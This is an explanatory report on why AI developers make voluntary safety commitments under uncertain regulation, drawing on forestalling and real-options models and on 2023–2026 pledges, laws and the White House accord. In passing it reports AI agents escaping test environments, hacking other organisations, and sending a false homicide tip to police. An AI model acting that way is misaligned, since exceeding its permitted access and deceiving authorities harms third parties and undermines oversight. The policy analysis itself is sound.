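# How firms respond to uncertain regulation of AI safety commitments

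## What firms decide, and what they do not know about future rules

Companies that build advanced AI systems often make voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises to follow safety practices that no law yet requires. For example, they promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, or let outsiders check their work. Most of these promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

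These firms decide under regulatory uncertainty, meaning they do not know whether a rule will come, when, what it will require or how officials will enforce it. A firm that spends heavily on testing this year has a head start if a new law demands that testing next year, but the law may never pass or may demand something else. Economists studied this choice in pollution control long before AI companies faced it, so there is theory and field evidence to draw on. The record for AI companies begins only in July 2023.

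### Four forms of commitment

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a voluntary pledge to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes its eight commitments on product safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the pledge was meant to be temporary. It carried no penalties or monitoring, and the companies kept it unevenly.

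Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each signatory agreed to publish its own protocol for handling severe risks, a commitment that is relatively easy to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight of the twenty signatories had not.

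Each of these companies wrote and published its own safety framework. A framework usually names capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out what the firm will do when a model reaches them. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for release and some form of oversight, but METR found conditions for holding back a release in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve also provide for their own revision, which makes them easy to loosen. Firms seem to have published around diplomatic summits. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 were all publishing frameworks there. Those are five of METR's twelve companies.

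A code of practice tied to a law is a borderline case under the definition. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is optional, but the duties it explains in detail come from the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, and also bind companies that don't sign.

In an industry accord, several firms take on the same duties, so that in principle no signer bears the burden alone. The closest recent example is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Six companies signed it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the president also signed the accord, it is partly a pledge to a government.

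### Whether, when, what and how

In the United States, it is still very uncertain whether a federal rule will come at all. As of 2 December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A House draft from June included three years of federal preemption, which displaces state laws on the same matter (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November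 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

State bills are hardly easier to predict. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. A firm that relied on the committee vote to predict the outcome would have been wrong. According to the article, the sponsor plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

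Timing is a separate problem, because a law can be passed years before its requirements take effect. The EU enacted the AI Act in June 2024, but the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers only on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images began to apply on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*). Certain users of high-risk systems will have to assess effects on fundamental rights from 2 December 2027, and the Commission is still taking comments on the template for that assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Legislators also move dates after a law has passed. In 2026, Utah moved the start of its law on transferring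 personal data between social media services to July 2027.

A bill's requirements can change while its title and sponsor stay the same. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI regimes, traces one costly requirement, hiring an outside evaluator. New York's RAISE Act included it at first but dropped it before signing, after fierce opposition. California's SB 53 began without it, gained it in July 2025 and lost it again before the final text. A developer that hired an auditor in the summer of 2025 to prepare for SB 53 would have met a requirement that was gone when the governor signed the bill in September. A year later, Illinois made outside evaluation mandatory in SB 315.

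A law's content can also change after it passes. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it on 14 May 2026 with a notice-based law, before any court had ruled on the suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law drops many of the safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is moving toward stricter rules. Its original text would have barred new state obligations on developers in three areas. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she also wants audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

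Enforcement is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, and the EU is now the test case. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In early November the Commission sent the two companies further questions about these incidents. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), said that information requests always come first and that investigations are possible. A month later Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing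 unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests.

It is also unsettled whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research activities and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) noted in October that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The fine could reach 3% of yearly sales.

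American firms face enforcement even without an AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The commission's chairman promises to apply existing law strictly.

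The table lists the main rules and pledges that a developer active on both sides of the Atlantic had to follow.

| Date | Where | Rule or pledge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | US | Seven companies make safety pledges to the White House | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2024 | International | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | METR |
| Jun 2024 | EU | EU enacts the AI Act | CSIS |
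| Sep 2024 | California | Governor vetoes SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty | CSIS |
| Jul 2025 | US | Senate strikes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 99 to 1 | Broadband Breakfast |
| Sep 2025 | California | Governor signs SB 53 | CSIS |
| Dec 2025 | New York | Governor signs the RAISE Act | CSIS |
| Dec 2025 | US | Executive order sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Broadband Breakfast |
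| Feb 2026 | Utah | White House letter opposes HB 286, which later dies | Broadband Breakfast |
| Mar 2026 | US | White House proposes a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Broadband Breakfast |
| May 2026 | Colorado | Governor signs a lighter replacement for the 2024 AI Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| By Jun 2026 | Illinois | State approves SB 315, with mandatory outside evaluation | CSIS |
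| Jun 2026 | US | Executive order invites firms to give the government early access to models | CSIS |
| Jul 2026 | US | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Baeza Garcia |
| Aug 2026 | EU | Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Stan |
| Sep 2026 | US | Six companies sign the White House accord | Crowell & Moring |
| Nov 2026 | US | Trahan's outline lets stricter state laws stand | Broadband Breakfast |
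| Dec 2026 | EU | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images begins | The Brussels Times |

### The baseline decision

A simple model turns these unknowns into a decision on whether to commit. Let C be the cost of the commitment in evaluation staff, security work and releases delayed by testing. Let B be the benefit the firm gets whether or not a rule comes. For example, customers may prefer a careful supplier. Wildeford adds that a firm that follows common practice is safer if someone sues, because courts that judge negligence often look at what similar companies do. Let p be the chance that a rule comes, and S the amount the firm then saves by having committed early, for instance by avoiding a rushed overhaul or a fine.

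Suppose that complying from a standing start would cost K. A firm that does nothing expects to pay pK. A firm that commits pays C, receives B, and expects to pay p(K − S) for whatever the rule still demands. Subtract one from the other and K drops out. The firm should commit when

C − B < p × S, or equivalently p > (C − B) / S.

With illustrative values of C = 10, B = 4 and S = 20, the threshold is 6/20, so the firm commits if p exceeds 0.3. At p = 0.5, committing is worth 4 more than not committing, and at p = 0.2 it is worth 2 less.

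The chance that a rule comes is p, and the other unknowns affect the saving, S. If the rule is three years away and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, S is worth about 15 today instead of 20, and the threshold for p rises to 0.4. If the law requires a different kind of test and only half of the early work counts, S falls to 10 and the firm needs p above 0.6. Weak enforcement also lowers S. If 8 of the 20 is avoided fines and officials never levy them, S is 12 and the threshold is 0.5. Once S drops below 6, even a rule that was certain to come would not justify the commitment without a larger B.

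The model makes several simplifying assumptions. The firm decides once and cannot wait to see what happens. A loss of 2 matters exactly as much as a gain of 2. The value of p is also fixed, so the firm's promise has no effect on whether legislators act.

### Known and unknown odds

The rule p > 0.3 is only as reliable as the firm's estimate of p. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. A car insurer with decades of accident records faces something close to pure risk, while a company guessing at future AI law is much closer to ambiguity.

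The success rate of AI bills depends heavily on which bills are counted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. That is just under 12%, but the count covers AI bills of every sort. Among the state frontier bills in CSIS's comparison, plus Utah's, five had been decided by June 2026. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 succeeded, while SB 1047 and HB 286 failed. That is a 60% success rate, but from only five bills, which drew attention partly because they were serious contenders.

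Neither figure measures p, the chance that some rule will cover the particular practice a firm is considering, but one is well below 0.3 and the other well above it. Two developers with identical costs could each pick a defensible number and reach opposite decisions, and an outsider could not tell from the choice alone which cared more about safety. A developer can commit without an opinion on what Congress will do only when B is at least as large as C, meaning that its customers and insurers reward the practice enough to cover its cost.

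## Committing in order to keep a law from passing

Firms can try to lower the chance of a rule, whereas the baseline model assumes they can only guess at it. If the leading companies already test their AI models and let outsiders check the work, a legislator has less reason to spend a year on a bill that would force them to. Economists have modelled voluntary action to prevent a law, called forestalling, since at least the early 1990s, mostly for prices and pollution.

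### The price of keeping campaigners at home

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models a polluting industry, an environmental advocacy group and a regulator. The industry moves first and chooses V, the amount of pollution it will cut voluntarily. It cannot undo that investment later. The advocacy group sees V and decides whether to campaign for a law, which costs it k in time and money. If it campaigns, the regulator proposes a mandatory cut of M, which passes with probability p. Otherwise there is no proposal and the game ends. This p is narrower than the one in the baseline model, because it is the chance that a proposal passes given that the group has campaigned.

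A cut of size z benefits the group by z and costs the industry z², so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The regulator proposes the cut that maximizes benefit minus cost. Since z − z² peaks at z = 0.5, M is 0.5.

The group's decision comes down to one comparison. If it stays out, it gets V. If it campaigns, it gets M with probability p and V otherwise, and it pays k either way. Campaigning therefore raises the cut it can expect by p(M − V), and it stays out as long as this is no more than k:

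p(M − V) ≤ k, or equivalently V ≥ M − k/p.

The industry has no reason to go above V = M − k/p, because the extra cut costs money and the group is already staying out. It has no reason to stop short of it either, because a smaller V fails to prevent the campaign. So the real choice is between paying V² for certain and doing nothing, which costs M² with probability p. Forestalling pays when

V² < p × M².

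With M = 0.5 and k = 0.05, the required V is zero below p = 0.10, because the group would not campaign even if the industry did nothing. Forestalling is worthwhile when p is between 0.10 and about 0.17, not worthwhile from there to about 0.75, and worthwhile again above that. The table includes a check of one value in each range.

| p | V needed | Cost of forestalling (V²) | Expected cost of doing nothing (p × M²) | Cheaper choice |
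|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.030 | Forestall |
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Do nothing |
| 0.90 | 0.444 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Forestall |

At p = 0.12 the group is unlikely to win, so a small concession is enough to stop it from campaigning. At p = 0.9 the law is nearly certain to pass if the group campaigns, but the group will accept slightly less than M to save the cost of a campaign. At p = 0.5 the group would accept only a large concession, and the industry has an even chance of avoiding the law without conceding anything, so it risks the campaign.

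In the baseline model, a higher chance of a rule always made committing more attractive. When firms commit to keep a rule from passing, a higher chance can make committing less attractive. The success rate is about 12% for all state AI bills and 60% for the frontier bills. With the baseline threshold of 0.3, a firm would commit if it believed the 60% figure and hold back if it believed the 12% figure. With the numbers above, an industry trying to prevent a rule would commit at 12% and hold back at 60%. Both sets of costs are invented, so the reversal matters more than the exact figures.

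Whether forestalling is worthwhile also depends on the cost of campaigning, k. Rearranging the condition gives k > p × M × (1 − √p), and when M is 0.5 the right-hand side is at most about 0.074. If k is higher than that, forestalling is worthwhile at every p for which the group would otherwise campaign.

The advocacy group does not lose when the industry forestalls. At p = 0.12, campaigning against an idle industry would bring the group an expected cut of 0.06 for an outlay of 0.05, while forestalling gives it 0.083 at no expense. But this result assumes that the group can observe V and that the industry cannot withdraw it, and AI safety commitments often meet neither condition. Outsiders cannot easily measure how well a developer tests its models, and companies can revise their own safety frameworks. A campaigner who expects a company to loosen its promise once the bill has failed will want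 a bigger promise or one that is harder to undo.

Lyon and Maxwell argued against a common view, held by the OECD among others, that firms act only under a strong and credible threat. They pointed to American companies that were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in 2004 even though the Bush administration had rejected mandatory curbs. Twenty-eight large companies had formed the Chicago Climate Exchange and pledged a 4% cut by 2006. Lyon and Maxwell also suggested that as an issue matures and p rises, voluntary action might come in an early burst, fade, and return shortly before a law passes. They offered this as an idea for further study and did not test it on data.

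### When nobody knows what a campaign costs

In the model so far, the industry knows k exactly. In the second half of their paper, Lyon and Maxwell let k take a low, middle or high value. They raise the uncertainty by making the low and high values more likely while keeping the average the same.

The industry now has four sensible options. It can do nothing, or choose a V just large enough to keep out a high-cost group, a middle- or high-cost group, or a group with any cost. A V between these levels would cost the industry more than the next lower one without keeping out any other group.

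In one set of simulations, p is 0.9 and k is 0.12, 0.17 or 0.22. The levels of V that keep groups out are 0.37, 0.32 and 0.26 respectively, rounded up to the next hundredth. The industry picks 0.32 when it is almost sure that k is 0.17, and still does when that probability falls to 66%. When all three values of k are about equally likely, it picks 0.37, because 0.32 would leave a one-in-three chance that a low-cost group campaigns, and with p at 0.9 that campaign would almost certainly produce a law. By the paper's formulas, the industry's expected cost is about 0.143 if it picks 0.32 and 0.134 if it picks 0.37.

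The other set of simulations keeps p at 0.9 but lowers k to 0, 0.05 or 0.10. A group that campaigns for free will do so unless the industry volunteers the full M, so deterring every possible group saves nothing. Deterring the middle-cost group takes a commitment of 0.45, and deterring the high-cost group takes 0.39. The industry picks 0.45 when it is nearly certain of k but 0.39 when the three values are about equally likely, so more uncertainty makes it commit less. This is because 0.45 now fails against the low-cost group a third of the time, while 0.39 is more likely to succeed because a high-cost group is more likely. The difference in expected cost is small, though, at about 0.213 for 0.45 and 0.210 for 0.39.

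Lyon and Maxwell conclude that uncertainty about the campaigner is more likely to raise voluntary action when campaigning is expensive on average. They also give a sufficient condition for keeping every group from campaigning, which is that the gap between the k values, divided by the average, is smaller than p times the chance of a low-cost group. In the first set the ratio is 0.29 and the limit is 0.30, so the condition just holds. In the second set the ratio is 1, and the condition fails by a wide margin.

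AI developers in the United States face many possible campaigners because each statehouse has its own sponsors and advocates. Some, like the sponsor of Utah's HB 286, seem to persist easily. If ten states each had an independent one-in-three chance of having such a campaigner, the chance that none did would be under 2%. A promise that satisfies the typical campaigner would then almost certainly fail to satisfy one in at least one state. This pushes firms either to promise nearly everything a law would require or not to try to prevent one. A federal rule that displaced state laws would leave firms with only one legislature to satisfy.

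### Whether promises weaken support for a law

Lyon and Maxwell assume that advocates respond strategically to voluntary action. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how real people respond. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, and the conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. Participants said how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary programme by the companies concerned and answered the question again.

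The researchers varied the programme's depth (whether companies would use 70% or 30% recycled content in their plastic containers) and its breadth (whether all or half of the companies in the industry would join). Even modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company took part.

Malhotra (2019), a summary for general readers, reports simulations in which the side that wanted regulation won 68% of the time when the industry did nothing, 16% when every company joined a shallow programme, and 4% when every company joined a deep one. The shallow programme therefore achieved about four-fifths of the deep programme's reduction (52 of 64 points). If the cost of recycled content rose with its square, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model, the shallow programme's 30% standard would cost less than a fifth as much as the deep programme's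 70% standard. An industry that only wanted to avoid a law would choose the shallow programme and focus on getting every company to sign.

Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work. He thinks this makes it more important for independent bodies to monitor what companies do and tell the public.

The effect may be weaker outside an experiment. Participants heard about the programme and then gave an opinion, without hearing any critic call 30% inadequate. AI companies do have such critics, including former employees. A promise might also backfire by showing that a safety practice is affordable, which is a standard argument for requiring it of everyone. Finally, the experiment was about packaging. Voters who would accept half-measures on plastic may be less willing to accept them on software that breaks into other people's computers, though they may also know much less about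 which measures are inadequate.

### When some firms can leave it to others

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the industry acts as one player. Real companies decide separately, and each would like the others to bear the cost of forestalling a law. Suijs and Wielhouwer studied this problem for financial disclosure in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (2019).

Their model has two firms competing for an investor's money. Each firm either succeeds and pays a high return or fails and pays nothing, and the investor can also choose a safe alternative. Before learning whether it will succeed, each firm chooses how accurate its public reports will be, from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. A regulator sees these choices and decides whether to impose a minimum standard, which is costly. The firms then publish their reports, and the investor decides where to put the money.

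Without outside pressure, managers have a reason to stay vague. Suppose that success pays 2, the safe alternative pays 1 and a firm succeeds 60% of the time. With no report, an investor expects 1.2 from the firm and invests. In this example, a bad report changes his decision only if it is accurate more than 60% of the time. A manager who dislikes swings in funding can avoid that risk by keeping reports less accurate than that.

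Suijs and Wielhouwer find that, for risky investments, firms facing the threat of regulation disclose just enough to make a mandatory standard not worth its cost to the regulator. The lower that cost, the more they have to disclose. This resembles the rule V = M − k/p, with the regulator's costs in place of the campaigner's.

When regulation is costly, both firms can keep the regulator away by disclosing equally. When it costs less, they can do so only if one firm discloses more than the other. One firm then ends up better off, so both may hold out for the better position and self-regulation may collapse. Suijs and Wielhouwer also find cases, with safer investments, in which one firm discloses everything and investors do better than under regulation.

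Suijs and Wielhouwer infer that a regulator need not recruit the whole industry, and that a few market leaders may be enough. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that breadth of participation mattered most. The conclusions probably differ because investors can move their money to a transparent firm, while voters cannot avoid a pollutant by favouring a clean producer. Dangerous AI systems are closer to pollution, because a careless developer can harm people who never chose its product. So a handful of careful leaders should reassure an AI regulator less than Suijs and Wielhouwer's model would suggest.

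Industries have had mixed success in preventing regulation by acting first. Hedge funds tried to avert regulation by becoming more open, but the United States and the EU both passed laws covering them. American companies improved their reports on environmental liabilities in the early 1990s under pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but not by enough, and new rules followed in 1996. But in many countries, industry still writes its own corporate governance codes. Suijs and Wielhouwer also cite evidence that drug companies acted to avert possible price regulation.

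A firm's motive for making a voluntary commitment is hard to establish, even in hindsight. Many American firms published financial information before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it. Some scholars have interpreted this as the market working properly, and others as an attempt to prevent regulation.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, raises the same question for AI companies. President Trump signed the 308-word document with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

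Each company committed to setting up four layers of control. The company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator will assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the companies as saying that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They added that they would take these steps whether or not a law required them.

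Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties, puts no agency in charge of supervision and sets up no government certification. It also leaves open what the auditors must test and who they will be. In an Associated Press report carried by KSL, former Federal Trade Commission adviser Sarah Myers West said the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that were in the pledges made under President Biden. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called it no substitute for hard law.

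A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favorable. It suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break public promises, which might end up "quelling some of the concerns fueling calls for further AI regulation". This is close to a definition of forestalling, presented as a benefit. The commentary also raised the questions of what would happen to a new developer that never signed and whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action.

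The president's position fits well with the view that firms make commitments to keep a law from passing. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* reported his view that the companies can monitor themselves without further regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the terms told companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and monitor themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the event to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

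In June 2026 the administration had already issued an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to new models. It had earlier cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with federal officials. Companies that accept the invitation therefore seem unlikely to be trying to prevent a rule from this president, but they might be trying to prevent one from Congress, the states or a later president.

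The accord doesn't fit Lyon and Maxwell's model exactly. In the model, an industry has to act before anyone starts a campaign, but Obernolte and Trahan had already introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, so someone had already paid k, the cost of starting one. Voluntary action after that point only adds to the industry's costs in the model, because the bill goes ahead anyway and p, its chance of passing, is fixed. If the companies were trying to forestall the bill, they must have hoped to lower p by weakening support for it, which is the effect that Malhotra, Monin and Tomz measured.

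On that view the accord looks broad but fairly shallow, the combination that was cheap in their experiments. All six companies were among the twelve with published safety frameworks, but Microsoft and Amazon, also among the twelve, did not sign. The promise of outside audits is more substantial on paper, since audits are also a main feature of the FRONTIER Act.

There is no sign that the accord slowed that bill. Trahan's November revisions made it less attractive to companies than the July version. But the Democrats' midterm victory had strengthened her position, and the accord may have weakened support among other members of Congress.

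By early December the accord had gained some deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA. Each company agreed to hire an auditor and, by the end of the year, to form its internal team and announce how it will implement its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, links the meeting to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

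A rising threat could explain the firmer terms. In the example with k = 0.05, raising p from 0.12 to 0.15 doubles the V needed to keep the group out, from 0.083 to 0.167. The summer's hacking incidents may also have made campaigning cheaper by giving advocates free publicity, and a lower k raises the required V too. At p = 0.12, lowering k to 0.045 raises it to 0.125, and at k = 0.03 forestalling would no longer be worthwhile. The White House may equally have been following up on something it had announced.

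### Other reasons to sign

OpenAI's conduct is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that firms signed the pledge to keep a law from passing. Two weeks before the signing, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act. A company that wants a binding law on audits has little reason to sign a pledge to prevent one.

The original bill, however, would also have limited what states could demand, so a company could back it to avoid stricter or conflicting state rules. Trahan's November outline offers a way to check this. If OpenAI keeps supporting the bill without the limits on states, avoiding state law was probably not its main aim.

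Other signatories were also seeking outside checks. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, based on the body that oversees American brokerage firms. The talks began before the alarm over AI safety in September, so they were not a response to it. Such a body could prevent some of the free-riding that worried Suijs and Wielhouwer if it could discipline its members. It would also be a familiar way for an industry to keep making its own rules.

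A simpler explanation is that firms make commitments to satisfy customers and investors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. A company whose product has just broken into someone else's network needs to reassure buyers whatever Congress does. Some critics quoted in the Associated Press report thought the chief executives' earlier calls for caution were meant to please investors before their companies went public. The economics article *Private Politics and Public Regulation* gives a theoretical basis for this kind of motive, showing that when no regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts. It also finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

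Companies may also have signed to stay on good terms with the president. The Cato commentary mentions export controls that had in effect banned some of Anthropic's models from the market, and warns that the accord gives the executive wide latitude to impose sanctions. A developer in that position has reason to fear the administration more than a bill. The White House's response to an incident in October suggests how much pressure officials can apply without a statute. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a homicide to a Philadelphia police website, the White House said that notification and remediation were "not optional", although the accord does not mention notification.

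Finally, some signatories may expect a law and want to prepare for it or influence its content. The passage about codifying the four steps fits this motive better than the motive of preventing a law, although the phrase "may make sense" is noncommittal.

A wish to prevent legislation explains the president's part in the accord better than it explains the companies'. He opposes new rules, and the accord gave him an answer to people who want them. The companies had several reasons to sign, and at least one of them, OpenAI, was supporting a law at the time. Their response to outside audits should reveal more about their motives than signing did. Each company is due to have hired an auditor by the end of December, and Trahan's bill would make audits compulsory. A company that hires an auditor and then lobbies against the audit requirement would seem much more likely to have signed to prevent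 a law than one that hires an auditor and supports the requirement.

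## Committing now or waiting for the rules

A company that expects a law, or even campaigns for one, still has to decide when to prepare for it. If it builds its safety programme now, the programme may not fit the law, but if it waits for the final text, it may have to build in a hurry. The firm in the baseline model does not face this choice because it decides once and cannot wait.

### What waiting is worth

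The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the standard account of this problem in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared a chance to invest to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A firm gives up its option when it invests. If the investment is costly and hard to undo, and useful information is on its way, the option has a value, called the option value of waiting, and the firm should count losing it as a cost of investing today. A worthwhile project can therefore still be worth postponing.

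Suppose a developer is sure a testing rule will come but does not know what form it will take. Committing now costs 10 and brings an early benefit of 3, perhaps from customers who prefer a tested product. Let m be the chance that the rule matches what the firm has built. The firm pays nothing more if it matches and another 10 if it doesn't. A firm that waits builds the right programme the first time but must rush, which raises the cost to 12.

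On average, committing now costs 10 − 3 + 10(1 − m), which is 17 − 10m. Waiting costs 12. Committing is cheaper when

17 − 10m < 12, or equivalently m > 0.5.

The threshold is the value of m at which the savings from waiting equal its cost. Waiting saves the firm 10(1 − m) by sparing it from building twice. It costs 5, the sum of the lost early benefit of 3 and the rush premium of 2. Waiting is therefore worthwhile at m = 0.4, where it saves 6, but not at m = 0.6, where it saves only 4.

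These numbers assume that a mismatch makes all the early work useless. If half of it carries over, rebuilding costs 5, and committing is cheaper at any m above zero. Much safety work probably does carry over in part. Staff who know how to test a model for hacking abilities stay useful whatever form the government wants the results in, though a long contract with an auditor loses its value if the law later disqualifies that auditor.

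The example also leaves out discounting. If the rule is two years away and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, the later payments are worth less today, and m has to exceed about 0.65.

A bigger omission is the chance that no rule comes. If a rule comes with probability p, committing costs 7 + 10p(1 − m) and waiting costs 12p, so committing is cheaper when p(2 + 10m) > 7. At p = 0.8, the probability of a match, m, must exceed about 0.68. Below p = 0.58, waiting is cheaper even for a firm certain of a match. A developer that used the 60% success rate of state frontier bills as its estimate of p would need to be about 97% sure that its programme would fit to justify committing, and one that used the 12% rate for all AI bills would find waiting cheaper.

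### How company practice became California law

The calculation so far assumes that the firm can estimate m, the chance of a match, but not change it. But legislators often copy what companies already do, because a working practice shows that a requirement is feasible. An early commitment can therefore raise m. If it raises m from 0.4 to 0.6, committing costs 11 on average, which is less than the 12 for waiting. A firm that still used 0.4 would wait by mistake.

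In *What They Are Saying*, the office of California state senator Scott Wiener listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had promised to test their models and set up safety protocols, and said that his bill SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and then asked a group of experts to suggest workable rules for frontier AI. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and Wiener drew on the report for SB 53.

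The statute's findings make the same link, stating that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). A large developer must now publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights. Most of these topics already appeared in companies' own frameworks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, but they can do this in a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks that many of them already released.

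For a company with a framework, m was close to 1, because the law left the content to the developer. The law sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so both a strict framework and a lenient one would meet the requirement.

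Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It preferred these requirements to the technical mandates in SB 1047, and argued that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. On 19 December, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

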